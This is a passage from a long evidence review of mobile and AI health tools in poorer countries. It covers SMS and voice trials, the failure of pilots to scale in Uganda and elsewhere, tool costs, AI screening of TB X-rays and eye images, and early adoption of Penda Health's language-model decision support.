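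The calls seem to have changed which contraceptive method some couples used, but not how many couples used one. Couples in the group with calls were more likely to use a reversible method such as condoms or the pill (33.7% compared with 30.0%) and less likely to have had a sterilisation since the birth (12.9% compared with 14.9%). The share using any contraception was almost the same (69.1% compared with 69.7%). The increase in reversible methods is fairly credible, because the researchers had named this outcome in their published plan and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

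The other significant results need more caution. LeFevre and colleagues compared the groups on more than 100 measures, so about five would look significant even if the calls did nothing. Vaccination at ten weeks was 2.8 points higher in the call group, but the share of children fully vaccinated at one year did not differ clearly. Fewer mothers in the call group breastfed immediately after birth (68.3% compared with 71.7%), which the researchers had little reason to expect.

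These estimates are for women the researchers found by going from house to house. The ordinary service takes phone numbers from government registers, and it reached only about 18% of pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh. If use of reversible contraception rose by the trial's 3.7 points among those women, it would rise by about 0.7 points among all new mothers in the state. That may still be worthwhile because each call costs so little, but it is much smaller than what people usually mean by a change in health behaviour.

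South Africa's MomConnect reaches a much larger share of its target group. After a nurse confirms her pregnancy, a woman registers by phone and gets texts until her child is one. *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that after three years the service covered over 95% of public clinics and 63% of women attending their first antenatal appointment. According to *Digital health in South Africa*, about 80% of the intended messages were sent successfully, though this does not show how many women read them.

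The evidence that MomConnect improves health is much weaker than the evidence on its reach. Registered women in the Western Cape had fewer stillbirths and other bad outcomes than unregistered women, but registration was not randomised. Women who have a phone and come to the clinic early enough to register probably differ from those who do not, and a pregnancy that ends early leaves less time to sign up. Forecasts for such services have often rested on little data. *Forecasting the Value for Money of Mobile Maternal Health Information Messages* used interviews with 356 women at six Johannesburg clinics about an earlier text service to project its value if 60% of pregnant women in Gauteng province enrolled.

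### Why effects shrink

Reminders and messages are a kind of "nudge", an attempt to change what people do without new rules or much money. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found that nudges had much smaller effects in trials run for governments than in trials published in academic journals. They compared 26 trials from journals with all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. In the journal trials, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, an increase of a third over the comparison groups. In the units' trials, which involved 23 million people, nudges raised it by an average of 1.4 points, or 8%.

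"RCTs to Scale" compares nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by two US nudge units, which found smaller effects. It attributes about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest arose because the two sets of trials tested different kinds of nudge, so the comparison does not show what happens to a single nudge as it is scaled up. Still, mobile health trials seem to follow a similar pattern. The first WelTel trial raised reported adherence by about a quarter, while the much larger Kilkari program raised the use of reversible contraception by 12% and had no measurable effect on its main outcome.

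The order in which the HIV trials appeared mattered more than selective publication in the strict sense, which does not explain the results because researchers published the disappointing trials too. Policymakers acted when they had two favourable Kenyan trials, and the large trials that found no effect came years later. An intervention that gets early attention because its first trial went well will tend to do worse in the next one, even if nothing about it has changed.

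Better usual care probably did as much as chance to remove the measured benefit of WelTel. Researchers planning the trial in pregnant women expected 30% of those without texts to remain in care, but 69% did. In the meantime, Kenya had introduced simpler treatment for all pregnant women with HIV and, in its 2015 national guidelines, told staff to use phones more. Clinics had also begun to trace women who missed appointments, and nurses were calling patients in both groups, sometimes on their own phones. Part of what WelTel offered had become usual care, so patients may still have benefited from it even though a trial could no longer detect this as an effect of WelTel.

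Better care also leaves fewer failures to prevent. In the first trial, 38% of patients who received texts lacked good adherence, compared with 50% of those who did not, a reduction of nearly a quarter. In the Nairobi trial, only 19% of patients dropped out under usual care, so the same proportional reduction would be a gain of about 4.4 percentage points. That trial's confidence interval extends to a gain of about 4.1 points, so it narrowly excludes even this. Applying the proportional reduction to the current failure rate will still give too hopeful a forecast, but a much closer one than carrying over the original 12 points, which will be badly wrong.

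It is harder to tell whether the results differed because of the populations or by chance. The patients in Cameroon had been taking HIV drugs for longer than those in the original Kenyan trial, and may have had settled habits that texts could not change. But the people in the Nairobi trial were new to care, as the original patients had been to treatment, and the texts did not keep them in care.

Weaker delivery clearly mattered for Kilkari. Besides the changed SIM cards, the service lost two companion programmes when India expanded it, one that trained village health workers and one that gave them aids to use on home visits. The calls were originally meant to reinforce what these workers told families in person. LeFevre and colleagues call the loss of effect as programmes grow a "voltage drop".

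Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found a similar pattern across many kinds of development programme. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she adjusted for study size. The effects of the same kind of programme also varied widely from one study to the next. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimate for a national service and widen the range around it.

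There is less evidence that the effects fade as the novelty wears off. Patients failed to answer 32% of the messages in time in the first WelTel trial, and 51% in the longer trial with pregnant women. By then Kenyans were getting far more messages of every kind, which competed with the weekly "Mambo?" But the Kenyan health workers were still treating malaria better six months after their reminders stopped, and Kilkari's subscribers listened to about as much of each answered call at the end as at the beginning.

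## Why did so many pilots never become lasting services?

Even a tool whose effect doesn't fade can help patients only while someone keeps it running. Many mobile health projects stopped when their grants ended, and Uganda's experience made the problem famous.

### Uganda halts new projects

Tomlinson and colleagues report that about 23 of 36 mHealth projects in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 did not get beyond the pilot phase. A map of the country's pilots in 2010 became a standard illustration of "pilotitis", the field's word for starting one pilot after another without expanding any. Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, reprint the map and say that the projects did little to coordinate or share information.

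McCann (2012), who worked for UNICEF in Kampala, wrote in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* that one team might track drug shortages in a northern sub-county on 50 Samsung phones while another did the same elsewhere on BlackBerries, and that the two teams probably could not combine their data.

In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry halted new eHealth projects, which include those using computers as well as phones. Projects could still go ahead with administrative approval, according to Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), some of whom worked at the ministry, write in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment* that the government wanted stronger oversight and rules first, so that public and donor money would do the most good. Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017) report in *Beyond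 pilotitis* that the ministry required future projects to exchange data with other systems, be sustainable and follow its existing data requirements.

Not everyone working in the field liked the halt. One reader commented on McCann's article that a remote district in another East African country had to give up a regional information system that worked well for an unfinished national one that local staff did not trust. The reader also worried that approval in Uganda might depend on personal connections.

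In January 2015, the organisers of a workshop on the policy that would replace the halt asked the 163 attendees to write down their top priorities. Most of the 132 answers concerned information services, technical standards or leadership. Only two concerned financial management, although lack of money is one of the main reasons pilots end.

The ministry then wrote the *Uganda National eHealth Strategy* for 2017 to 2021 and *The Uganda Health Information and Digital Health Strategic Plan* (2021) for the years up to 2025, but pilots continued. Kiberu, Mars and Scott (2017), in *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, found that most projects were still proofs of concept in a small area. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) lists more than 50 tools that Uganda had piloted over the previous decade, many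 now considered redundant. The government was again calling for an end to pilots, and was also looking into AI chatbots for areas with poor access to care.

Fifty pilots in ten years is a slower rate than 36 projects in two years, so the halt may have reduced the number of pilots. But the two counts probably used different definitions, and we don't know how many pilots there would have been without the halt.

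### How weak the base rate is

Uganda's 23 out of 36 is the most precise figure available for how often pilots fail to grow, but it is a poor base rate because it covers one country in two early years. Tomlinson and colleagues also wrote only about four years later, when some of the projects could still have expanded.

Karamagi, Muneene and colleagues (2022), in *eHealth or e-Chaos*, made a much larger count, of 738 digital health tools in sub-Saharan Africa between 2011 and 2021. They report that 53% were "established", meaning that the tool had run for at least two years and was meant to continue, while 42% were pilots, 34% were at an unknown stage and 6% were informal. These shares add up to 135% because they counted a tool once for each part of the health system it served, such as finance or staffing, and then divided by the number of tools. Dividing the same counts by the total of 1,005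 entries gives 39% established, 31% pilots, 25% unknown and 5% informal.

Even 39% is probably too high, because Karamagi and colleagues found no reports of failed pilots. They suspect that project teams don't publish failures, partly for fear of how their funders would react. A tool can also count as established if it has run for two years in a single district.

Other counts are too small or vague to show how many pilots became lasting services. Of 20 projects in *Mobile Health Initiatives in Vietnam*, 5 were still running and 15 had finished, but several of the 15 were research projects meant only to collect data for a time. *Integrating mHealth at point of care in low- and middle-income settings* (Wallis, Blessing and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 industry list of over 400 programmes in Africa, "very few" of which had reached scale. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa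 and Low-Resource Settings* cites a more hopeful WHO survey, in which pilots were becoming rarer and large projects more common. But in January 2026, Jiwa, Ngatia and colleagues wrote in *Africa’s Digital Health Revolution* that the vast majority of digital tools still don't get past the pilot phase, though they gave no count.

Perhaps a third to a half of projects get beyond the pilot stage in some sense. The share that become a national service is probably far lower, but nobody has measured it. A good estimate would require following a fixed list of pilots for perhaps ten years.

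Not every closed pilot is a loss. Kenyan clinics lost little if they stopped sending weekly texts that had failed to keep patients in care. A forecast needs separate estimates of the chance that a tool survives and the chance that it works.

### When the money or the engineers leave

For eight months in 2016, community health workers in northern Malawi used a smartphone app that led them through the examination of a sick child. They told the researchers it made them more confident in their decisions. When the funding ended, the project team removed the app because it might go out of date. The project's coordinator, John O'Donoghue, said in an interview for *The arduous path to make mHealth work at last* (Irwin, 2018) that the software was open source but the health ministry had nobody to install it widely or maintain it. He thought running it nationally would cost several million euros a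 year.

Removing the app was probably the right decision. Medical guidelines change, as WHO's did when it switched the recommended treatment for children with chest indrawing from injections in hospital to amoxicillin at home. A decision-support tool that nobody updates will keep showing the old advice as if it were current.

In Samoa, a tool ended up unused even though its developers had consulted the government from the start. New Zealand paid for a text-message service to help Samoans stop smoking, and its developers adapted the messages to local smokers' preferences. In a small trial without randomisation, more people quit than before. The health ministry received a licence to run the service, but two years later the service had not started. McCool, Dobson and colleagues, who worked on the project, say that the ministry was being reorganised and that the service had no secure place in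 the tobacco control budget. They also acknowledge that their evaluation did not fully count contributions from people outside the budgeted staff, so the service probably looked cheaper than it was.

Tanzania's electronic immunisation register ran into trouble after it had grown far beyond a pilot. It records each child's vaccinations so that staff can see who has missed a dose, and more than 5,000 health facilities in 15 of the country's 26 regions once had it. In 2018 a WHO specialist, Garrett Mehl, told Irwin that Tanzania's health ministry was "exceptional" because it had understood early that the system would need at least five years to settle in.

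Mantel, Hugo and colleagues (2025) visited 101 Tanzanian facilities in late 2021 for *Impact of electronic immunization registries and electronic logistics management information systems*. About a third had stopped using the electronic tools because of technical problems that nobody local could fix, although Tanzania had looked like a model for other countries three years earlier. Tanzania had relied on outside companies for repairs, and several regions gave up the system once that support ended. The one-third figure is only approximate because the researchers chose the facilities by set criteria rather than at random, and the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted clinics everywhere.

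Hardware can also keep a pilot from becoming a lasting service. Wallis and colleagues describe a Chinese pilot that gave participants phones with the app already installed. Updating the app would have required a new phone for every user, which the project could not afford.

A service with many users and a government contract can also close, as Babylon's did in Rwanda. The British company offered medical consultations by phone, and more than two million people had registered for its Rwandan service, Babyl. The government signed a ten-year agreement with the company in 2020. Babylon collapsed in 2023, mainly because of losses in its business elsewhere, and Babyl closed with it. A ministry that depends on one foreign supplier is exposed to that supplier's losses in other markets, which it cannot control.

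### Filling in everything twice

Many projects built their own databases, which national systems could not read. In South Africa's Western Cape province, the government's hospital record system, Clinicom, does not let outside apps exchange data with it. A pilot app there can work well in one clinic but remain unconnected to the records that doctors use elsewhere.

A service can last without exchanging data with other systems. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, China spent about $100 million on a system for reporting infectious diseases, which 68,000 health facilities were using by the end of 2010. According to Huang and colleagues, the system does not connect to hospitals' own records, so doctors have to provide the same details twice. It survived because the law required the reports and the government paid for the system. A donor's pilot has neither a legal requirement nor government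 funding behind it, so staff can drop it when the extra typing becomes a nuisance.

The most common form of double work is recording the same information on paper and on a tablet. Mantel and colleagues studied electronic immunisation or vaccine-stock systems in Guinea, Honduras, Rwanda and Tanzania, and none had fully replaced paper at the time. In Tanzania, the researchers compared each electronic record with the paper register and the child's vaccination card. Accuracy was 60% in facilities that used only paper or only the electronic system, and 45% in those that used both.

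Clinics that keep both paper and electronic records may simply be the ones with the most problems. But the result makes sense, because two sets of records mean more copying and more chances for them to disagree. Managers understandably hold on to paper because the power fails and the software crashes. But the paper then removes most of the time savings that would give staff a reason to keep the tablet in use. An earlier review of Tanzanian facilities found that those that had gone paperless for a time were more likely to use the electronic system than those keeping both.

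### Tools that staff seldom opened

People sometimes stop using a tool that still works. From 2019 to 2023, a government-funded research programme in the Philippines gave community health workers free subscriptions to UpToDate, a commercial reference work on diagnosis and treatment. After the first year, the workers told researchers that they liked it.

*Adoption of an Electronic Decision Support Tool for Capacity Building* (Elepaño, Tan-Lim and colleagues, 2026) then analysed the supplier's usage records, which the earlier evaluation had not covered. Nearly all subscribers were community health workers, and the rest were midwives. The share who logged in at least once in a month averaged 3.57% in 2021, 1.07% in 2022 and 1.50% in 2023. Even in the best year, over 96% of subscribers did not open the tool in a typical month.

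Use rose in months when project staff held study sessions with the workers, and fell after typhoons and power cuts. Heavy workloads, too few devices and the tool's lack of local languages also kept people away. Most of those who did log in read articles written for patients, so the tool served mainly as a textbook, not as advice during a visit. The logs miss some use, because workers shared devices and read together. But even if actual use were five times as high, it would be a small fraction of what researchers recorded in the trials of decision-support tools for sick children, where project staff kept in regular contact with the clinics.

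### What the tools cost to run

In *Costs of testing sick children in primary care with pulse oximetry*, Horton, Adombi and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running the TIMCI project's oximeters and decision-support tool. They added up the costs of equipment, training, software and any extra tests or hospital stays, then subtracted savings such as antibiotics that staff no longer prescribed.

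For a small Tanzanian clinic with both devices, the yearly cost was about $583, made up of $184 for training, $132 for equipment and $267 for running the software. The same package for 5,000 Tanzanian facilities, roughly the number that had the immunisation register, would cost about $2.9 million a year. That total excludes supervision, whose cost Horton and colleagues could not estimate, and a one-off $80,400 per country to develop and launch the software. A national programme might pay less per clinic for the software, because many clinics would share the cost of servers and technicians.

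The cost per child depends mostly on how busy the clinic is. The net cost per 100 children tested was about $17 in Kenyan health centres, which saw about 80 sick children a week, and $70 in small Tanzanian clinics, which saw 42. Senegalese health posts saw only about 11 a week, and staff there tested fewer than half of the eligible children. Horton and colleagues give a net cost of about $385 per 100 children in Senegal, but the components they list add up to only about $282. Either figure is several times the cost anywhere else, and the small rural clinics that most need help with decisions often have few patients.

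The savings were small because the drugs were cheap. A course of amoxicillin cost 33 to 44 cents, so the large fall in antibiotic prescribing in Kenya saved about 10 cents per child. The main benefit, less antibiotic resistance, does not appear in a clinic's budget.

The TIMCI trial found no fall in severe complications, so Horton and colleagues could not calculate a cost for each complication prevented. They conclude that usual care was cheaper and slightly better for patients. On that evidence, a finance ministry has good reason not to pay for the package.

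### Systems that lasted

mTrac, one of the few projects that Uganda approved during the halt, became a national service. It started as a pilot in two districts in 2009–2010. Each week, health workers use their own phones to text figures on disease cases and stocks of malaria drugs, following a form the ministry already required. By March 2013 mTrac covered every government health facility, and by June 2015 it covered about 4,400 facilities, including private ones.

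mTrac cost about $4.5 million to start, and foreign donors paid most of it. The ministry took over some of the running costs but not the cost of the text messages. Huang and colleagues report that shortages of the main malaria drug fell from 25% to 14% over 18 months, but they had no comparison group, and one author worked for UNICEF, which had developed the underlying software. The ministry had to suspend a version for village volunteers because the supply chain could not respond to the shortages they reported. In the TIMCI trial, too, the health system could not act on the better information it received.

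Rwanda introduced its immunisation register in all 505 facilities that give vaccines between September 2019 and January 2020. It finished moving away from paper in early 2024. The register was built on DHIS2, free software for health statistics that began in South Africa in the 1990s and now runs in about 40 countries. Rwanda relied mainly on its own money and technicians. Mantel and colleagues think this local expertise and the quick national launch may explain why Rwanda succeeded where Tanzania did not.

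Kilkari, the Indian phone service for mothers, also outlived its pilot, despite its modest effects. Sarah Chamberlain of BBC Media Action told Irwin that the government was already registering pregnancies and births, and saw the calls as a way to encourage women to supply their details. She also credited patient donors and years spent building a relationship with the ministry. The government took on the cost of the calls in 2016.

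Most of these services do one simple thing, such as sending a weekly report or playing a recorded message. They also gave the government something it already wanted, and they had funding for years rather than months. DHIS2, for example, has had support from Norwegian and American aid and from the Global Fund, a large international health donor.

These features don't guarantee a lasting service, because the failures had some of them too. Mantel and colleagues credit both Tanzania and Rwanda with strong political support, and Tanzania's register was a simple idea with patient backers, but it lacked people in the country who could repair it. McCool and colleagues describe a family planning app for community health workers that is no longer used on the Tanzanian mainland, where it began, but went on to run at scale in Zanzibar after several revisions. The same software can fare differently under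 different health authorities.

Nearly all the pilots that became lasting services collect data for managers or send messages to families. Tools that advise nurses during a consultation are harder to sustain because they need clinical updates and a device in the room, and their advice is of little use to managers elsewhere. The Zanzibar app is a partial exception because it combines advice on contraception with record-keeping.

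A service can also last without working well. India's text service for people who want to stop smoking signed up 180,000 users in its first month, but some of them had never smoked. In Rwanda, 83% of the health workers who used the register could add a new child to it, but only 21% could use it to list children who had missed a vaccine, which is its main purpose. Evidence that benefits last after a project ends is usually weak. *Sustainability of the Effects and Impacts of Using Digital Technology* reports that four of five gains from a maternal health project in Nigeria's Ondo State remained a year after it ended, but the researchers judged this from participants' stories.

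### WHO's attempts to impose order

WHO first responded to the disorder with planning tools. In 2015 it published MAPS, a toolkit that project teams use to score their readiness to expand. In 2017 it published a standard classification of digital health tools, because governments and donors often could not tell that two projects were doing the same thing under different names.

WHO's 2019 guideline recommended ten kinds of digital tool, including decision support for health workers, but attached conditions. For instance, it recommended combining patient records with decision support only where the health system could run them together. The conditions address the causes of failure described here fairly well, but the guideline is only advice, and donors can still start new pilots without WHO's approval.

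The same is true of WHO's global strategy on digital health for 2020 to 2025, which presents digital tools as a way to speed up progress towards the UN's health goals. Karamagi and colleagues, most of them WHO staff, searched up to the end of 2021 and still found "unprecedented" duplication within and between countries. Nearly a quarter of the tools they found came from published articles and were missing from WHO's own register of projects. Two years was too short for the guideline to show much effect, so these findings are better evidence of the size of the problem than of whether the advice works.

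National governments have more power to enforce such rules. In Malawi, a research centre at Mzuzu University made MAPS, a WHO toolkit, compulsory. Irwin reported in 2018 that anyone who proposed a mobile health project had to spend several days there working through it. Projects that could not show they had the staff, money and technical support to expand did not go ahead unless someone found a solution.

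## Has AI that reads medical images done better?

Unlike the rule-based tablet tools for sick children, software that reads medical images learns from thousands of labelled pictures to pick out the patterns that go with a disease. Clinics in poorer countries have used it for longer than any other medical AI, mainly to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays.

Several months of antibiotics can cure tuberculosis, but many people who have it are never diagnosed. WHO estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026). More than 3 million patients a year are never reported to health authorities. X-rays can reveal many of these missing cases, but most small clinics have nobody trained to read them.

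### A score, a threshold and a second test

A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, and within minutes the software gives it a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. A higher score means tuberculosis is more likely, but the score is not a probability. Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold gives a sputum sample for a molecular test, usually Xpert, which detects the genetic material of the bacterium. Staff normally start treatment only after that test. The score determines who gets the test, which is slow and expensive to give to everyone.

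In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) measured how changing the software's threshold affected its accuracy among 52,835 people screened in Uganda. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software flagged 79.1% of people with tuberculosis (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94.8% of people without it (its specificity). At a threshold of 0.1, it flagged 89.9% of people with tuberculosis but cleared only 83.6% of people without it.

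Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have tuberculosis.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 40 | 45 |
| People without it flagged | 517 | 1,632 |
| Sputum tests needed | 557 | 1,677 |
| Tests for each case found | 14 | 37 |

The lower threshold finds about five more cases and requires 1,120 more tests, or roughly 200 for each extra case. Many programmes could not supply that many tests. WHO (2025) reports that only eight of the 30 countries with the most tuberculosis had access to rapid molecular tests at more than half of their diagnostic sites.

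Nobody tested the Ugandans who scored below 0.1, so Sung and colleagues estimated sensitivity by assuming that one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis. If three in 1,000 had it, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold falls to 66%. But some of the apparent false alarms are early disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports on 483 South Africans who lived with a tuberculosis patient. More than 30% of those whom the software flagged but whose routine sputum test was negative later turned out to have the disease.

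### Two trials in Malawi

WHO (2021) said programmes could use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, wherever WHO already advised screening. This recommendation was conditional and rested on low-certainty evidence, mostly about accuracy, and the software's effect on patients was still unknown.

The first randomised trial to look at this was *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021), which divided 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre into three groups. One got usual care, one got an HIV test, and one got an HIV test plus an X-ray read by software, followed by a sputum test if the score was high. Within 56 days, 5 people in the usual-care group had started tuberculosis treatment (1.1%), compared with 8 in the HIV-test group (1.6%) and 15 in the X-ray group (3.0%). Among those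 treated, half of the X-ray group had started within a day, and half of the usual-care group within 11 days.

These are small numbers. The researchers had expected 17% of the usual-care group to start treatment. The X-ray group did clearly better than usual care, but its advantage over the group that got only the HIV test could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show how much the software added. At day 56, two people in the X-ray group and two under usual care still had undiagnosed tuberculosis. Four people in the X-ray group had died, as had three in each of the other groups.

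The threshold also led the software to flag too many people, 305 of the 448 it scored. Only 12 of the 279 who then completed a sputum test had tuberculosis. This helps explain why each year of healthy life gained cost $4,620, in a country with an income of about $400 per person. That figure is probably too high, because it includes only eight weeks of benefit and leaves out infections that early treatment may prevent.

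A second Malawian trial studied patients who were much more likely to die. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, randomised admission days at Zomba Central Hospital. Adults with HIV admitted on some days got an X-ray read by software and two urine tests for tuberculosis on top of usual care. The share who started tuberculosis treatment was 22.2%, compared with 11.5% of those admitted on the other days. But 54 of 207 (26.1%) died within 56 days, compared with 52 of 208 (25.0%) of those admitted on the other days.

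Most of the extra treatment resulted from a urine test that Malawi's guidelines already recommended. Staff gave it to 97% of patients on the trial's testing days and 38% on other days. Many of the extra patients treated had no other test confirming tuberculosis, so some may not have had it. The trial was also too small to settle whether the intervention reduced deaths. It would have needed about 1,090 patients in each group, before any allowance for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 20%.

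### Screening people who feel well

The patients in Malawi had come for care, but many programmes now take portable X-ray machines to villages and slums, where most people have no symptoms. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa to see whether a CRP test, the same blood test for inflammation that ePOCT+ used, could save sputum tests. Adding the CRP test did not help. The X-ray software alone found 69 of 73 cases at about $5,450 per case detected, while the software plus CRP found 60 at about $7,490.

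Of the 100 people with confirmed tuberculosis by the end of follow-up, 46 had none of the disease's four main symptoms, so a nurse asking about those symptoms would have missed them. The teams identified 78 people with tuberculosis at enrolment, and 70 of them were on treatment 56 days later, a much better result than for the hospital referrals in the TIMCI trial.

Setting the threshold caused more trouble. Scores depend on the X-ray machine as well as the lungs, and the researchers had to reset the thresholds early in the trial, using older surveys done with similar equipment. Even then, the software flagged 30% of people in Lesotho for a sputum test and 9% in South Africa. A programme that copies its threshold from another country may run out of tests or miss patients without noticing.

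In Delhi, the health service has run this kind of screening at a larger scale. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that the service X-rayed 168,568 people in 349 slum clusters between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377, 16,866 people completed a molecular test, and 877 had tuberculosis. That is one case for every 192 people screened, or 0.52%, almost the same rate as in southern Africa. The programme had no comparison group, so some of the 877 might soon have been diagnosed anyway.

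### How widely programmes use it

In March 2026 the head of the Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's tuberculosis care, said that more than 22 of the countries it supports were using AI-assisted screening, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). The number of countries gives little idea of how many people get X-rays. For example, HEJNU's *Uganda expands community TB screening with AI-powered mobile X-ray units* describes 14 new machines for several districts.

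Still, the software has got much further than most mobile health pilots. WHO approved six products in June 2025 (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025), so a ministry need not depend on one supplier. In July 2026, the health organisations Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated price cuts of up to 65% for public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries. Under that deal, buyers pay a yearly fee for each X-ray machine and can screen as many people as they like (EATG, *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software*, 2026).

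Funders are becoming more selective about where to screen. The Global Fund's *Quarterly tuberculosis update* (2026) gives low priority to mass X-ray camps for the general population, particularly those that have found fewer cases than expected, but suggests using X-rays and software first to save test cartridges. Being selective makes sense because, if only 10 of the 10,000 people in the example had tuberculosis, a threshold of 0.5 would mean about 67 sputum tests for each case found instead of 14.

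### Photographs of the eye

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent much of the vision loss. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who used to take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed software that grades the photographs almost at once.

In 2020 Beede and colleagues at Google published *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, a study of how eye-screening software worked in 11 Thai clinics. Of 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months, the software rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade. Some nurses had no room they could darken, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. The protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist. This could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes, so some nurses discouraged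 patients from taking part. The software also needed an internet connection. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

The software's accuracy was not among these problems, and it held up in later work. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,940 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 91% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, while specialists grading the same photographs caught 85%. Both correctly cleared 95% of the patients without such disease. The study did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight.

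A Rwandan trial by Mathenge and colleagues, also from 2022, tested whether giving patients their results faster made them more likely to see a specialist. All 275 participants had a positive result from AI screening. Half, chosen at random, immediately heard the result and the advice to see a specialist, while the others waited three to five days for a human grader. Within a month, 51.5% of the first group had gone to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of the second. The interval for this 12-point gap runs from about zero to 24, so, like the first WelTel result, the gap is probably an overestimate.

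### Why reading images may travel better than giving advice

The software reads X-rays, which nobody in the clinic could do before. Nurses already have opinions about whether a coughing child needs amoxicillin, and in Cambodia they often preferred their own judgement to the tablet's advice. Few nurses have their own opinion about a shadow on an X-ray. They also have almost nothing to type, which makes it harder to enter guesses. A high score leads to one obvious action, a sputum test, often on the same day and in the same place. In both the Blantyre trial and the Delhi programme, about 91% of the people flagged completed that test.

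Most of these figures come from projects with their own radiographers, vehicles and follow-up staff, so a health ministry may get worse results. Reading images with AI also takes more equipment than using a tablet-based tool. MacPherson and colleagues list power cuts, poor internet, scarce repair staff and limited laboratory capacity as likely obstacles elsewhere. Much the same problems ended Tanzania's immunisation register in several regions.

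The main benefit may come from screening more people rather than from reading each image better. Reither and colleagues set their threshold to catch about 90% of cases, so perfect software would have found about 11% more. But 36% of the adults in the households they visited were out. If the absent adults had the same rate of tuberculosis as those at home, reaching them would have added about 57% more cases, and probably more, because over half were men, who have higher rates. Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds by age and sex, which raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%, or about one extra patient in a programme with 50 cases, without flagging more healthy people.

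Speed helps only where patients are waiting for somebody to read the image. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in Britain to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. This had no significant effect on how patients progressed towards a lung cancer diagnosis. British patients already had radiologists, so the same gain in speed would be worth much more in a Thai clinic that waited weeks for a specialist's reply.

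### Do more cases found mean fewer deaths?

There is good evidence that image-reading software finds cases, and some evidence that it gets people treated sooner. No trial has shown that it reduces deaths, and experience with other tuberculosis tests gives reason for caution. Burke and colleagues note that most randomised trials of Xpert in outpatients have failed to show less illness or fewer deaths, although it is a better test than the microscopy it replaced. This may be partly because clinicians often treat on suspicion. In the Blantyre trial, two of the five patients treated under usual care had no laboratory confirmation, so a better test would have changed little for them.

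The urine test that drove the extra treatment in Zomba reduced deaths in two earlier trials, both among high-risk hospital patients. People found by community screening are at much lower risk. Many feel well, and treating them may benefit the neighbours they would have infected as much as it benefits them. A trial that follows only the people screened will not measure the benefit to neighbours. Detecting it would require randomising whole communities and measuring how much tuberculosis remained some years later.

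The next results may not answer the question either. Veeva's *Evaluation of CAD-based triage for CXR interpretation during TB screening* describes a randomised trial of 23,835 people comparing software with an on-site radiologist. Its stated aims are to compare how many X-rays the radiologist calls abnormal and how many people are diagnosed with tuberculosis.

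## What have trials of language models in these clinics found?

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read free-form notes and write advice. It gives feedback on decisions that staff already make, as the tablet tools for sick children do, unlike software that reads X-rays. The best-documented example is AI Consult. Penda Health, a chain of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

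Before it tried a language model, Penda used fixed rules. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that in 2019 and 2020 the company built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. There was no comparison group, and Penda was also working on quality in other ways. The rules covered few of the conditions that clinical officers see, whereas a language model can comment on a feverish baby or an adult with chest pain without anyone writing a rule for either.

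### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, the clinical officer had to click a button and choose what to get feedback on. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* counted 258,106 visits over the next eight months. Officers used the tool in 21.7% of them, with use rising from 4% to 47% over that time. The researchers also spoke to 42 staff, and concluded that overconfidence limits the use of a tool that officers have to ask for feedback, because an officer who is wrong but sure has no reason to click. Korom and colleagues give a higher figure for the first version's adoption, about 60%, perhaps because use kept rising after the count ended.

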